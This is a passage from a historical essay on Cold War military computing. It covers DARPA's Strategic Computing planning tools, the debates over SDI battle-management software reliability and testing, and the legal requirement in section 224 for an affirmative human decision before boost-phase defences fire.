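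Reis had reason to speak well of his agency's work, and the Commerce Department's report warned about cuts to AI research. Without a published calculation, the claim is best treated as praise. The evidence is much stronger that planners used DART in a real operation and that it made their work much faster.

The Army and Air Force saved a similar amount of time with another transport program, the Automated Airload Planning System, which arranged cargo inside aircraft. The system used each item's shape and weight to keep the aircraft balanced, and cut the time to prepare or change a load plan from about a week to about an hour.

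Planning for a sudden crisis is still slow. Retired General Paul Selva, a former head of US Transportation Command, told Breaking Defense (2024) that planners would say they need at least days to run the numbers properly, or perhaps hours if they are very fast. A crisis is usually under way before they finish, so they rely on estimates. A faster simulation helps only after somebody has decided which units are going and where, and those decisions may keep changing in the first days of a crisis.

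### Submarines and nuclear war plans

DARPA also planned a broad assistant for submarine commanders, the Submarine Operational Automation System, and awarded contracts for the first phase in January 1989. A submarine has more than 400 subsystems, according to a Naval Submarine League article written as the second phase was about to begin. The program was to combine data from these subsystems with sonar and other information about the enemy, then offer the commander a set of choices. DARPA's long-term goals included cutting errors in describing the tactical scene tenfold and doubling the effectiveness of the weapons.

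A submarine commander usually has more time than a fighter pilot, and a team of officers to consult. But the commander's information is less certain, because the crew may hear a distant submarine only faintly and know only its rough direction. Like FRESH, the program therefore had to explain its recommendations.

The commander could reject the system's advice, and the system would then revise it. Officials thought they might first install the system as an adviser alongside existing equipment. Some experts in industry and government argued that existing systems could already meet the Navy's needs, but DARPA chose to pursue longer-term technology and tackle the hardest parts first. One proposed set of software tools could already draw up a tactical picture and make forecasts, but the complete system was still a concept, which DARPA expected to spend four or five years developing.

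The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment explored rapid replanning for nuclear forces. American planners matched weapons to targets long before any war, so the plan could have become out of date if an attack destroyed some of those weapons or the Soviet Union moved its mobile missiles. A faster planning program would have left the decision with the President, but the options it prepared could have influenced that decision, as with DARPA's design for the carrier group. Officers would also have had much less time to check the targets, because they would have been chosen in minutes rather than months.

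| Project | Job | How far it got | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitoring and scheduling ships | Regular use by the Pacific Fleet | Advice only |
| DART | Checking and revising deployment plans | Used during Desert Shield | Advice only |
| Automated Airload Planning System | Arranging cargo in aircraft | Used by the Army and Air Force | Advice only |
| Pilot's Associate | Helping a pilot throughout a mission | Simulators | Advice, and some actions such as releasing flares |
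| Submarine Operational Automation System | Helping a commander run and fight a submarine | Concept and early software | Advice only |
| Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment | Replanning the use of nuclear forces | Experiment | No release authority |

### The end of Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993. According to Roland and Shiman, nobody except the accountants noticed. DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the programme in ten years.

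The programme's original logic was that faster chips would make better computers, which would run better AI, which would make the military applications possible. Computers did become much faster, but DARPA never got the general-purpose expert system that was supposed to connect them to the applications. Stephen Squires, who managed the research on computer design, gradually made speed a goal in itself and aimed for a machine that could carry out a trillion operations a second by 1996. In June 1991 DARPA split its computing office into separate offices for software and hardware, dividing the work that Strategic Computing was meant to combine.

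The new massively parallel computers were also poorly suited to much of AI. They split a job among many processors, which works well for a weather forecast because each processor can take a different region. An expert system often has to apply one rule before it can determine the next one, so most of the processors would be idle. In May 1993 Congress's auditors accused DARPA of overemphasising hardware while the software for these machines was still too primitive.

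The programme did better in speech recognition and the understanding of written English, which both met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. Each could improve independently of the rest of the programme, whereas the Pilot's Associate needed several technologies to mature together.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". They note that Apollo's engineers had most of the components they needed or could expect to build them, whereas DARPA had to invent the components of machine intelligence, and nobody could plan how to join parts that did not yet exist. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who were involved in the agency's AI work, go further in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), arguing that simply assembling even excellent components does not produce intelligence, because abilities such as perception and reasoning have to influence each other constantly.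 They say that the Pilot's Associate and the self-driving vehicle "did not succeed", and that researchers then worked on separate problems for decades.

### Did the narrow projects succeed because they were narrow?

The projects that entered regular use each did one planning job, while those meant to help run a whole battle did not enter regular use. Roland and Shiman count DARPA's naval battle-management work as a success, but for planning and analysis rather than for directing a battle.

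A narrow scope alone did not make a system succeed. Many of the systems in the 1986 catalogue also did one specialised job, and few of them had reached the market. The useful planning tools had other advantages, any of which might explain why they did better.

Slow computers are one explanation for why some projects worked and others did not. In 1988 the Pilot's Associate ran at a sixth of the necessary speed, while a planner using DART could wait a few minutes for an answer. But faster machines would not have enabled the software to recognise a manoeuvre, and the main gaps Banks and Lizza listed in 1991 were missing methods and tools, not processing power.

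Budget cuts also slowed work on the shared technology that the broad projects needed. A 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit forced cuts across the government, and because President Reagan protected SDI, more of them fell on programmes such as Strategic Computing. However, the Pilot's Associate could not solve its hardest problems even with additional funding from its contractors and strong backing from the Air Force.

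DARPA's management probably did more damage. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a plan on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long. Robert Kahn, Robert Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had shaped the programme, all left within months of each other in 1985. The managers of the Pilot's Associate had no authority over the researchers whose results they needed. DART's small team could avoid most of these problems because it did not have to wait for a new kind of computer or a general-purpose expert system.

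The end of the Cold War weakened the case for some projects. The submarine system was meant to help American crews counter quieter and faster Soviet submarines, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, early in the planned development. DART suited the distant crises that now worried American planners. DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory committed about $66 million to further planning research between 1989 and 1998. The change in threat may explain why some projects received more support than others, but the Pilot's Associate was already in technical trouble when the Soviet Union collapsed.

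The Pilot's Associate provides the best evidence that the task itself mattered. Under the same managers and budget, the project produced a system that could diagnose a stuck valve but could not reliably interpret an opponent's manoeuvres. The valve was part of the pilot's own aircraft and engineers knew how it could fail, whereas an enemy pilot could do something unexpected and had good reason to. DART, like FRESH, worked mainly with facts about its own side and left its users time to reject a bad suggestion. These differences explain the results better than the number of jobs each program did, though with so few projects the evidence is limited.

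The successful projects also had little authority. In Rhea (2000), *The next 'new frontier' of artificial intelligence*, Alan Meyrowitz, who directed the Navy's AI research centre, distinguished "advisory" uses of AI, such as suggesting a medical treatment, from "automatic" ones, such as shutting down an overheating furnace. The tools that planners used were all advisory. Meyrowitz added that people were always in the loop to some degree, but this overstates human involvement in weapons with an automatic firing mode, such as Aegis.

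None of these AI projects had sole control of a defence or the authority to fire a weapon by itself. SDI's designers were considering giving machines much more independence. One proposal, Brilliant Pebbles, was a swarm of small orbiting interceptors that would find and attack missiles with little help from the ground.

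## Should SDI have been run by one computer system or many?

Safeguard had defended a single area from the ground. SDI's planners wanted to attack Soviet missiles at least three times: while their engines burned, while the warheads coasted through space, and when the warheads re-entered the atmosphere. The first attack required weapons in orbit, and the last would probably use ground-based rockets.

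Control was complicated by the satellites' orbits. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up is always moving over the ground, so the weapons within reach of the Soviet missile fields would change every few minutes. The Eastport Study Group, SDI's advisory panel on computing, assumed that each weapon platform could hit targets up to 2,000 kilometres away, an area of about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every Soviet missile rose from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the American weapons could fire at them in the boost phase. If the missiles rose from an area 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, about 10 percent could. The surviving warheads would then fly past other satellites, whose computers would have to take over the battle partway through.

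### One file of all the targets

In 1983 a Defense Department study team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, examined the technologies a missile defence would need. The battle-management volume of its report described an ideal system in which every sensor and weapon had all potentially relevant information. The system depended on a track file, which listed the position and motion of every object in the battle. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the same battle-management program would run on many platforms.

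If every platform had run the same program on identical files, they would all have arrived at the same plan and behaved as one system. Each could have worked out its own target and everyone else's. An enemy could not have stopped this defence by destroying a headquarters, because any platform could have run the whole battle.

Transmitting the data was feasible. Fletcher's team allowed 200 bits for each object, so a file of 30,000 objects came to 6 million bits. The team estimated a peak rate of about 10 million bits a second on any one link. Ten times as many objects would have needed ten times the rate, which the Office thought existing technology could handle.

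Keeping the copies identical was harder. Suppose the file lists missiles 7, 8 and 9, and the rule is that platform A fires at the first surviving missile and platform B at the second. A has received a message that missile 7 is destroyed, so it fires at 8. B has not received the message, so 8 is still second on its list, and it also fires at 8, leaving 9 untouched. A bank avoids such errors by recording every transaction in a fixed order, but that requires time and reliable links, and a nuclear battle might allow neither.

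Fletcher's team offered the ideal as a way to estimate how much computing a defence would need, and cautioned that it was not a design manual. The team also asked how well a system could assign weapons using only local data. Contractors still followed the ideal closely in the designs that the Eastport panel saw in 1985. They had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition that would make up less than 5 percent of the cost.

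The Fletcher study estimated that SDI's software would take 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later expected more than 40 million, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain. Even the lower figure was more than 13 times the size of Safeguard's real-time programs.

### Why Parnas resigned

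In May 1985 SDI's managers asked David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, to join the panel. He resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist known to quit after SDI's office hired him. He had not objected to military research before, and the essays he sent with his resignation leave politics aside. He later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

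A program that directs weapons contains assumptions about its targets, such as how they move and how they appear to a sensor. SDI's programmers could not be sure these assumptions would hold, because the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, perhaps as late as the day of the battle. An attacker could also jam or destroy parts of the network. Nobody could therefore predict which computers and links would still be working, or how much calculation they would have to do.

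Other military programmers faced some of the same uncertainty and dealt with it by testing and repairing their software. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software had to be tested on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle. Faults still appeared in combat, and programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix them. Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's software would have had its first realistic test in a nuclear war, which would have ended before anyone could find and fix a fault.

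Parnas thought this mattered more for software than for most machines. If a bridge holds a 20-tonne lorry, it will almost certainly hold an 18-tonne one, because a small change in load has a small effect. But a program might handle 9,999 targets and fail at the next because its counter had only four digits. Testers cannot try every case even in simple programs. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation that fully testing eight-digit addition on a pocket calculator, at one sum a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

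Parnas did not expect newer methods to help either. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. He also objected that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be wrong. Engineers have since proved much larger programs correct, but his second objection still applies. Expert systems rely on the knowledge of human experts, and Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

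Other scientists told the *Los Angeles Times* that Parnas had been too hasty, because the concept was still undeveloped and the panel existed to explore and try to solve its problems. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, argued in a debate at MIT that the software was feasible. Bowyer (2002) later built a course for computing students around Parnas's and Seitz's arguments.

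Parnas and Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, disagreed partly because they defined success differently. Parnas judged the software against President Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to Adams, Cohen thought any progress towards a complete missile defence would be a major accomplishment. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 90 percent would let 1,000 through. Such a defence could have ruined a plan to destroy America's missiles in their silos, but it would not have saved American cities if the warheads had been aimed at them.

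### The Eastport panel's battle groups

In September 1985 an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* described the defence as a "single organism" that would coordinate perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. The panel rejected this description in its report that December. An army does not coordinate every action of every soldier through its commander-in-chief, and the panel saw no reason for a missile defence to work that way.

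It proposed a hierarchy instead. Sensor and weapon platforms near each other would form a battle group, whose membership would change as the satellites moved. If several platforms were passing over a missile field when an attack began, for example, they would compare their views of each missile from different angles to fix its position, perhaps every 10 milliseconds. The group would send a summary to higher-level computers, which would combine the summaries of many groups about once a second.

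The higher level could work more slowly because it could tolerate larger errors in the targets' positions. A warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second moves 70 metres in 10 milliseconds. If the data is a second old, the position is wrong by 7 kilometres, which is too much for an interceptor to hit the warhead, but a commander can still judge the size of the attack. The panel concluded that the time available for coordination increases with the distances involved.

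Decentralisation also appealed to SDI's political supporters. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* compared a highly centralised communication system to Christmas lights wired in series, which all go out when one fails. The warning is fair for a network with one essential link, but it applies less well to Fletcher's ideal, because a platform that lost contact would still have had the program and its last copy of the file.

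### How many shots would go to waste?

Platforms that choose their own targets may fire at the same missile and let another escape. The panel estimated from a preliminary analysis and simulations that independent platforms would need only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system to destroy the same number of missiles in the boost phase.

The estimate depends heavily on how the platforms choose their targets. Suppose 100 missiles are rising and the platforms above them fire 100 shots, each certain to destroy the missile it is aimed at. A coordinated system gives every shot a different target and destroys all 100. If each shot is aimed at random, any one missile has a 99 percent chance of escaping each shot and about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of escaping all 100, so the shots destroy about 63 missiles on average.

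A coordinated system would have needed only 63 shots to destroy 63 of the 100 missiles, while a system choosing targets at random would have needed nearly 60 percent more. The difference grows as the defence tries to stop more of the attack. Destroying 90 missiles would take about 229 random shots.

Local information can reduce the waste. Suppose ten platforms have ten shots each. If each platform avoids firing twice at the same missile but otherwise chooses at random, the total destroyed rises only to about 65. If each fires at the ten missiles nearest to it, and no two platforms share a target, they destroy all 100 without communicating. In practice, some platforms would share targets. The panel's 20 percent penalty means that 100 shots destroy about 83 missiles, roughly halfway between these two cases.

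The overlap could be worse in a concentrated attack, because missiles rising close together might be nearest to the same few platforms. Platforms could hold back some shots until it was clear which missiles had survived, but by then the boost phase could be over.

An extra 20 percent also meant buying many more weapons than would be fired, because most would be out of range. If a tenth of them could reach the missile fields, firing 1,000 shots would require 10,000 weapons in orbit, and firing 1,200 would require 12,000. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra expense. It warned that designers would be tempted to save expensive hardware by writing cleverer programs, and that the United States could end up with a cheaper system that did not work.

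Coordination is worth much more when a defence cannot protect everything. In the first version of SDI, computers were to work out where the surviving warheads were heading and defend first the places with the fewest warheads aimed at them. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with 2,000 warheads and 1,000 targets. In a smaller example, five missile silos each face one warhead, five others each face three, and the defence has ten interceptors that never miss. It can save the first five silos with five interceptors and a sixth with three more. If the interceptors instead destroyed ten of the 20 warheads at random, only about three silos would survive on average.

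The panel did keep some wide-area coordination for the middle 20 to 30 minutes of the missiles' flight, to prevent too many warheads from reaching any one area. It admitted that this software would be difficult to test directly and that testing would have to rely on simulations.

### Could engineers test the parts and trust the whole?

Testing was one of the panel's main reasons for accepting some waste. The United States could not test its own missiles in a nuclear war either, but it trusted them because each flew independently. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners could expect about 80 out of 100 to do so in a war. The panel wanted battle groups to be independent in the same way. Engineers could then feed a simulated attack into one group, even after it was in orbit, and infer from the results how the whole defence would perform.

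This reasoning works for faults that occur at random, such as a dead battery. If each of ten groups has a one-in-five chance of failing this way, the chance that all ten will fail is about one in ten million. But a mistake in the software is present in every group that runs it, and in a war the attacker would choose many of the conditions the software faced. If a new Soviet decoy fools the program in one group, it will fool the others too, and all ten may fail together. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point about spare parts when it noted that an identical copy of a failed program will fail again under the same conditions.

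The panel suggested that different companies build different groups with their own hardware and software, so that a mistake in one was less likely to appear in the rest. It also wanted research on N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification. The computers run all the versions and choose among their answers, for instance by majority vote. If each of three versions is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in about three cases in a million. The panel said that different programmers might make the same mistakes, which would count against the method.

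*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the experimenters then ran it on a million more.

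Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and in the worst cases eight failed at once. Ganssle, who writes about embedded computers, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that they could reject the assumption of independence for this problem at the 99 percent confidence level. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

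Even a small overlap in errors makes a vote much less reliable. Suppose again that each of three versions is wrong once in 1,000 cases, but that a tenth of those errors occur on the same inputs in all three. The vote will then be wrong about 100 times in a million, rather than three. The experiment showed that engineers could not calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions failed independently. Diversity could still be useful, since the vote in this example is wrong about a tenth as often as a single version.

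The experiment used small programs written by students, so its failure rates cannot be applied to SDI. But SDI programs written by different companies would probably also have shared mistakes, because the companies would have depended on much the same intelligence about Soviet missiles. If that intelligence had left out a type of decoy, every version might have failed to recognise it.

Extra versions can also introduce faults. The space shuttle had four identical computers that voted on critical calculations and a fifth that ran a different program as a backup. Twenty minutes before an early launch, the backup program failed to synchronise with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

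Cost used to be another obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made programs cheaper to write. Lower costs do not make the versions' errors independent.

### What Congress's advisers found in 1988

Parnas and Seitz both sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of SDI, although the Office alone was responsible for the conclusions. The Office found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. It did not quantify the probability, but considered it large enough to take seriously.

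The Office based this judgment on experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network became highly dependable only after years of use and correction, which a missile defence could not have. American programmers had experience with defences for the end of a missile's flight, such as Safeguard, but not with the boost phase or the long middle stage. SDI's software would also have to change as Soviet weapons changed, and each correction might introduce new errors.

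By then SDI's designers had largely adopted the Eastport panel's approach. A typical design had three layers of computers. Local battle managers would direct the fighting, regional ones would settle competing claims on weapons and hand over targets, and one at the top would set the strategy. Some newer designs left out the regional layer.

The Office did not say which approach was better. It thought centralisation would put more strain on the computers and make the system easier to cripple, while decentralisation would require more weapons and more sophisticated software in each local group. Sceptics argued that a group able to fight by itself would need such complex programs that dividing the system would not make the job much easier. In a hierarchy, an enemy might also greatly reduce the defence's performance by disabling a few computers near the top. None of the designs was detailed enough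 to check these claims.

SDI's managers replied that the software problems were manageable and that they could test the system adequately. They pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis system without complete tests. The Minuteman comparison is weak, because each missile flew alone to a target chosen beforehand. Aegis is a better one, because it had to track and engage many moving targets. But Aegis crews could practise at sea against real aircraft, and engineers could correct the software between exercises.

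### Brilliant Pebbles

The Eastport panel had wondered whether 400 platforms of 10 tonnes each would be better than 40,000 of 100 kilograms. It could not settle the question, but suspected that many small platforms would be harder to destroy. SDI's planners first proposed hundreds of satellites carrying about ten interceptors each, so one successful Soviet attack on a satellite would have eliminated all of its interceptors.

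Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and his colleagues proposed putting each interceptor into orbit separately. If the Soviet Union destroyed one, the defence would lose only that interceptor. The proposal became Brilliant Pebbles, which replaced the earlier design in 1990. Each pebble was to have its own sensors, computer and rocket motors, and a protective casing that supplied power until the pebble was needed. Once a commander had enabled the pebbles, each could detect a rising missile's exhaust, calculate whether it could reach the missile, drop its casing and fly into the target.

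| Design | Information about targets | Choice of targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher's ideal | Every platform has a file of all objects | Every platform calculates the same overall plan | Copies of the file may disagree |
| Eastport's hierarchy | Detailed within a battle group, summarised for higher levels | Mostly made within each group | Some wasted shots; the upper levels may be vulnerable |
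| Brilliant Pebbles | Mainly from each interceptor's own sensors | Mainly made by each interceptor | One software error may affect every interceptor |

Brilliant Pebbles was the most decentralised of these designs but also the most exposed to shared errors, because its thousands of interceptors would have run much the same program. Each interceptor was simple enough to test by itself, but a successful test would not have shown how the interceptors would divide up the targets in a large attack.

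The early plans called for more than 4,000 pebbles. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI towards stopping a limited attack of up to 200 warheads, and the planned number fell to about 1,000. On the Eastport panel's assumptions, about 100 of these could have reached missiles launched from a wide area, but only 25 if the missiles were launched from one place.

Brilliant Pebbles ended for political and strategic reasons before anyone had resolved the doubts about its software. The collapse of the Soviet Union made a mass attack much less likely. The 1972 arms treaty banned missile defences based in space, and many members of Congress wanted to preserve it. In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress favoured a ground-based defence and left Brilliant Pebbles out of the first deployment. The Clinton administration gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles,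 such as those Iraq had fired in the Gulf War, and ended the programme in 1993. Its few flight tests had used single prototypes, so nobody had seen a large group of pebbles choose their targets.

### Who was right?

The Eastport panel agreed with Parnas, who had left it, that the software would contain errors, that it could not be fully tested short of war, and that no coming breakthrough would produce millions of lines of perfect code. The panel thanked him in its report. Parnas's and the panel's arguments were both reasons against building Fletcher's ideal unchanged, and SDI's designers moved away from it.

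The panel had the better argument about how to arrange the system, because battle groups would have kept fighting after losing touch with the centre. In the boost phase, wasting a modest number of shots was acceptable in return. However, the panel's figure of 20 percent was a preliminary estimate, and it did not apply to defences that had to choose which places to save.

Parnas had the better argument about whether the system could be trusted. Testing one battle group could not rule out a mistake that all the groups shared, and Knight and Leveson's results made it harder to believe that separate programming teams would solve the problem. He did not prove that the system would fail, and nobody built it. But the people asking the country to rely on it had to provide the evidence, and the panel acknowledged that no formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed. In *Professor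 Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview given a year after the panel reported, Parnas was still arguing against SDI.

How much trust the system needed depended on its purpose. If the United States had given up its nuclear missiles and relied on SDI alone, a 90 percent loss of performance would have been a disaster. If it had kept them, even an unreliable defence might have helped to deter an attack, because Soviet planners could not have counted on its failure. Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, replied to critics that the panel had discussed only technical and management questions and had no mandate to propose national policy. But the panel's report assumed that an early system would be useful mainly because it made the results of a Soviet attack less certain, and that assumption made the software's task look easier.

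Even if SDI had been allowed to let some warheads through, it would still have had to avoid firing at the wrong time. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that unsafe software might cause the system to accidentally destroy a satellite, space station or shuttle.

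## Who was to give the order to fire in SDI?

One reason to want a person in charge of SDI's weapons was the risk of shooting at a satellite or a shuttle by mistake, but there was little time for a person to decide. In November 1979 a conference of American officers judged a warning false in less than six minutes, which was quick for such a decision. The engines of a Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes, so a defence that waited for the same kind of conference would have missed the whole boost phase.

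The interceptor's flight would have taken most of those five minutes. Suppose that sensors and computers need 50 seconds to detect a missile, work out its course and choose an interceptor, which then flies at 8 kilometres a second. The table gives the greatest distance from which an interceptor could arrive before the missile's engines stop, depending on how long the system pauses for a person to decide. It leaves out the time the interceptor needs to reach full speed.

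| Engine burn | No pause | 30-second pause | 2-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, like the SS-18 | 2,000 km | 1,760 km | 1,040 km |
| 3 minutes, like the American MX | 1,040 km | 800 km | 80 km |
| 1 minute, a possible fast-burning missile | 80 km | None | None |

The number of weapons within reach of a missile depends on the area they can cover, and so on the square of the distance. A 30-second pause would therefore put 23 percent of the weapons out of reach of a five-minute missile and 41 percent out of reach of a three-minute one. To make up the loss, the United States would have had to put about 29 percent more weapons in orbit for the five-minute missile, or 69 percent more for the three-minute one. SDI's own advisers on the Eastport panel had accepted 20 percent more shots in exchange for simpler software, so adding weapons to allow half a minute of human judgment was not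 absurd, at least against the slower missiles.

A two-minute delay would have left only about a quarter of the weapons within reach of an SS-18. In June 1980, officers needed roughly that long to start doubting the figures on their screens. Against a missile that burned for one minute, even an officer waiting to press the button would have been too slow.

Lasers, which SDI was also studying, would have eased the problem. A beam crosses 2,000 kilometres in less than a hundredth of a second, so nearly all the time saved on flight could have gone to deciding whether to fire. But a laser has to hold its beam on one missile before turning to the next, so in a mass attack it too would have had to start firing early.

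### From the Senate hearing to a locked battle group

In April 1984, senators asked the Reagan administration who would give the order to fire. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, dismissed the question as hypothetical. This was reasonable in that SDI had no design yet, but DARPA already expected missile defence to be almost entirely automatic, and the burn times of large missiles were already known.

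It was also the right time to ask who would give the order, because the answer affects the system's design. Whoever holds release authority needs a link to the weapons, and the weapons need a lock that only an authorised order can open. Safeguard's engineers had already learned how much trouble such requirements cause when they are added late.

The Eastport panel offered a partial answer in 1985. It wanted to divide the defence into separate battle groups, so each group could require its own release order and a commander could arm some groups without arming the rest. If he feared an accidental launch of a single Soviet missile, for instance, he could arm just enough weapons to stop it. A fault in an armed group could then do only as much damage as that group's weapons allowed.

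The satellites' motion makes it harder to give the order to fire. A platform in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second. If it can hit targets 2,000 kilometres away and passes straight over a missile field, it can cover the field for about nine minutes. A commander who armed specific platforms would soon find them out of range, so he would have done better to name a region and permit any platform passing over it to fire.

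The panel favoured battle groups partly because they could go on fighting after losing contact with the centre, but a locked group that has lost contact cannot receive the order to fire. Jamming would then disable the defence without destroying any weapons. Sending the order before the attack would avoid this, but an armed group that lost contact could not receive an order to stop.

### What section 224 forbids

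In December 1987, the U.S. Congress made human decision-making a legal requirement for SDI. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (Public Law 100-180, 1987) is headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making". It bars every federal agency from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of command and control systems that would let a strategic defence in the boost or post-boost phase "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

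Almost every part of that sentence matters.

The ban applies to development, so an agency could not build a fully automatic system even if it promised to leave it switched off. It covers lasers as well as interceptors because it refers to damaging or lethal fire without naming a weapon. It binds the agencies that develop the system but does not govern how a President uses one that already exists.

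The section covers two phases of flight. The post-boost phase is the few minutes after the main engines stop, while the missile releases its warheads and decoys. The section leaves out the long coast through space, when people would have had the most time to decide, and the last minute or so before impact, when they would have had the least. It would not have covered a defence like Safeguard, which attacked warheads near the end of their flight.

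The act gives no reason for drawing the line there. One likely reason is that a boost-phase weapon fires at a rocket that has just left the ground, perhaps before anyone can be sure where it is going, whereas a warhead falling towards North Dakota is much harder to misinterpret.

The word "affirmative" rules out a system that fires unless a human overrides it in time. But the section requires a decision only to initiate fire. It does not clearly require a new decision for every shot, so a commander could presumably give the order once and let computers choose the targets.

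The section does not define "appropriate level of authority". It does not name the President, the Defense Secretary or any commander, or specify who decides what level is appropriate. Read literally, the phrase could cover a general or the officer on duty. The section also does not specify how much evidence that person must have, or how long before firing they may make the decision.

| Arrangement for a boost-phase defence | Does section 224 allow it? |
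|---|---|
| An officer approves each shot | Yes, if the officer's level of authority is "appropriate" |
| A commander releases the defence after a launch, and computers choose the targets | Yes, on the same condition |
| A commander arms the defence in a crisis, and it fires hours later when missiles rise | Unclear |
| The defence stays armed at all times, and a crew can only stop it | Probably not |

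The third arrangement is hard to classify, and the timing favours it. On a generous reading, the commander makes the affirmative decision by arming the defence, and the computer carries it out. A stricter reading is that the commander has only given permission, and the machine initiates fire when it detects a missile. The wording supports either reading. A court asked to choose between them might well decline, as the federal courts did when Clifford Johnson challenged launch on warning.

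The U.S. Congress had some reason to leave the level of authority open. In the same act, it told the Defense Department to report on what SDI's technology could do within five to ten years. The missions it listed included defence against a limited Soviet attack aimed at disrupting the National Command Authority, meaning the President and the Defense Secretary. If only those two could order the defence to fire, it might fail in an attack meant to kill them.

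### Brilliant Pebbles and the attack without a crisis

With Brilliant Pebbles, the swarm of orbiting interceptors, a commander would have made the human decision at the start, by enabling the interceptors. To reverse it, he would have had to get an order, within the few minutes of the battle, to every interceptor that could still fire, so in practice the decision to enable them was the one that mattered.

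Arming the defence in advance suited a mass attack fairly well. Most people expected a nuclear war to grow out of a crisis, which might have given a President hours or days to consider whether to arm it. If he had armed it, nobody would have needed to find him within 50 seconds of a launch warning.

It was much less suited to the limited attacks that SDI turned to in 1991, because these included missiles launched by accident or without permission. The 1987 act had already named accidental launch among the missions for the Pentagon to study. An accident need not follow a crisis. It might happen while the pebbles were locked and the President was asleep, and the missile would be out of the boost phase before the first conference call had reached a decision.

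There were essentially two ways to use a boost-phase weapon against an accidental launch. The pebbles could stay armed in peacetime, which would be hard to reconcile with section 224 and would worry anyone launching a rocket, or a duty officer could have the authority to fire and use it within seconds. The alternative was to give up on the boost phase and leave the missile to ground-based interceptors, which would have more time. The programme ended before anyone had to choose.

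### Is the law still in force?

Section 224 remained law after the programme named in its heading ended, but Congress repealed several neighbouring sections. In 1996 it repealed section 226, which barred the Defense Secretary from deploying any missile defence without a specific law, and in 2011 it repealed section 222, which restricted SDI contracts with foreign companies. The U.S. Code (2010), the official compilation of general and permanent federal laws, records both repeals and includes the full text of section 224.

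In December 2024 Congress gathered many missile-defence provisions into new sections of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, and repealed the older versions. It did not move Section 224. In an edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* that includes the 2024 changes, the section remains as a note beneath an unrelated section on weapons budgets. The note used to quote the law but now summarises it in the past tense, stating that the section "prohibited" the government from supporting such systems.

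The ban does not appear to have lapsed, although a reader could easily conclude from the summary that it has, particularly as the same page uses the past tense for laws that have expired. The section contains no expiry date, and the editors record no repeal, although they note many other repeals from 2024 on the same pages. The summary does not change the law either. According to the *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which edits the Code, a federal statute is the law whether it appears in the Code as a section, as a note or not at all.

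So section 224 was still in force after the recodification. A later act could have repealed it. The defence act of December 2025 revised missile-defence policy, but that policy is a general statement of aims in another part of Title 10, and changing it would not by itself lift section 224's specific ban on automatic fire.

Congress also kept the ban when it returned to the idea of weapons in orbit. The U.S. Code records that in 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based layer of interceptors capable of boost-phase defence, if money was available. The plan was to include a test bed for the whole fire-control process, from detecting the target to hitting it, and perhaps a live interception in fiscal year 2022. Under the ban, that fire-control system would have had to include an affirmative human decision.

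### Golden Dome

President Trump's Golden Dome programme has made the old section relevant again. Executive Order 14186, which began the programme in January 2025, calls for space-based interceptors that can hit missiles in the boost phase. That June, senators who wanted to put the programme into law introduced the *Ground and Orbital Launched Defeat of Emergent Nuclear Destruction* bill (U.S. Senate, 2025), whose title also refers to weapons in orbit.

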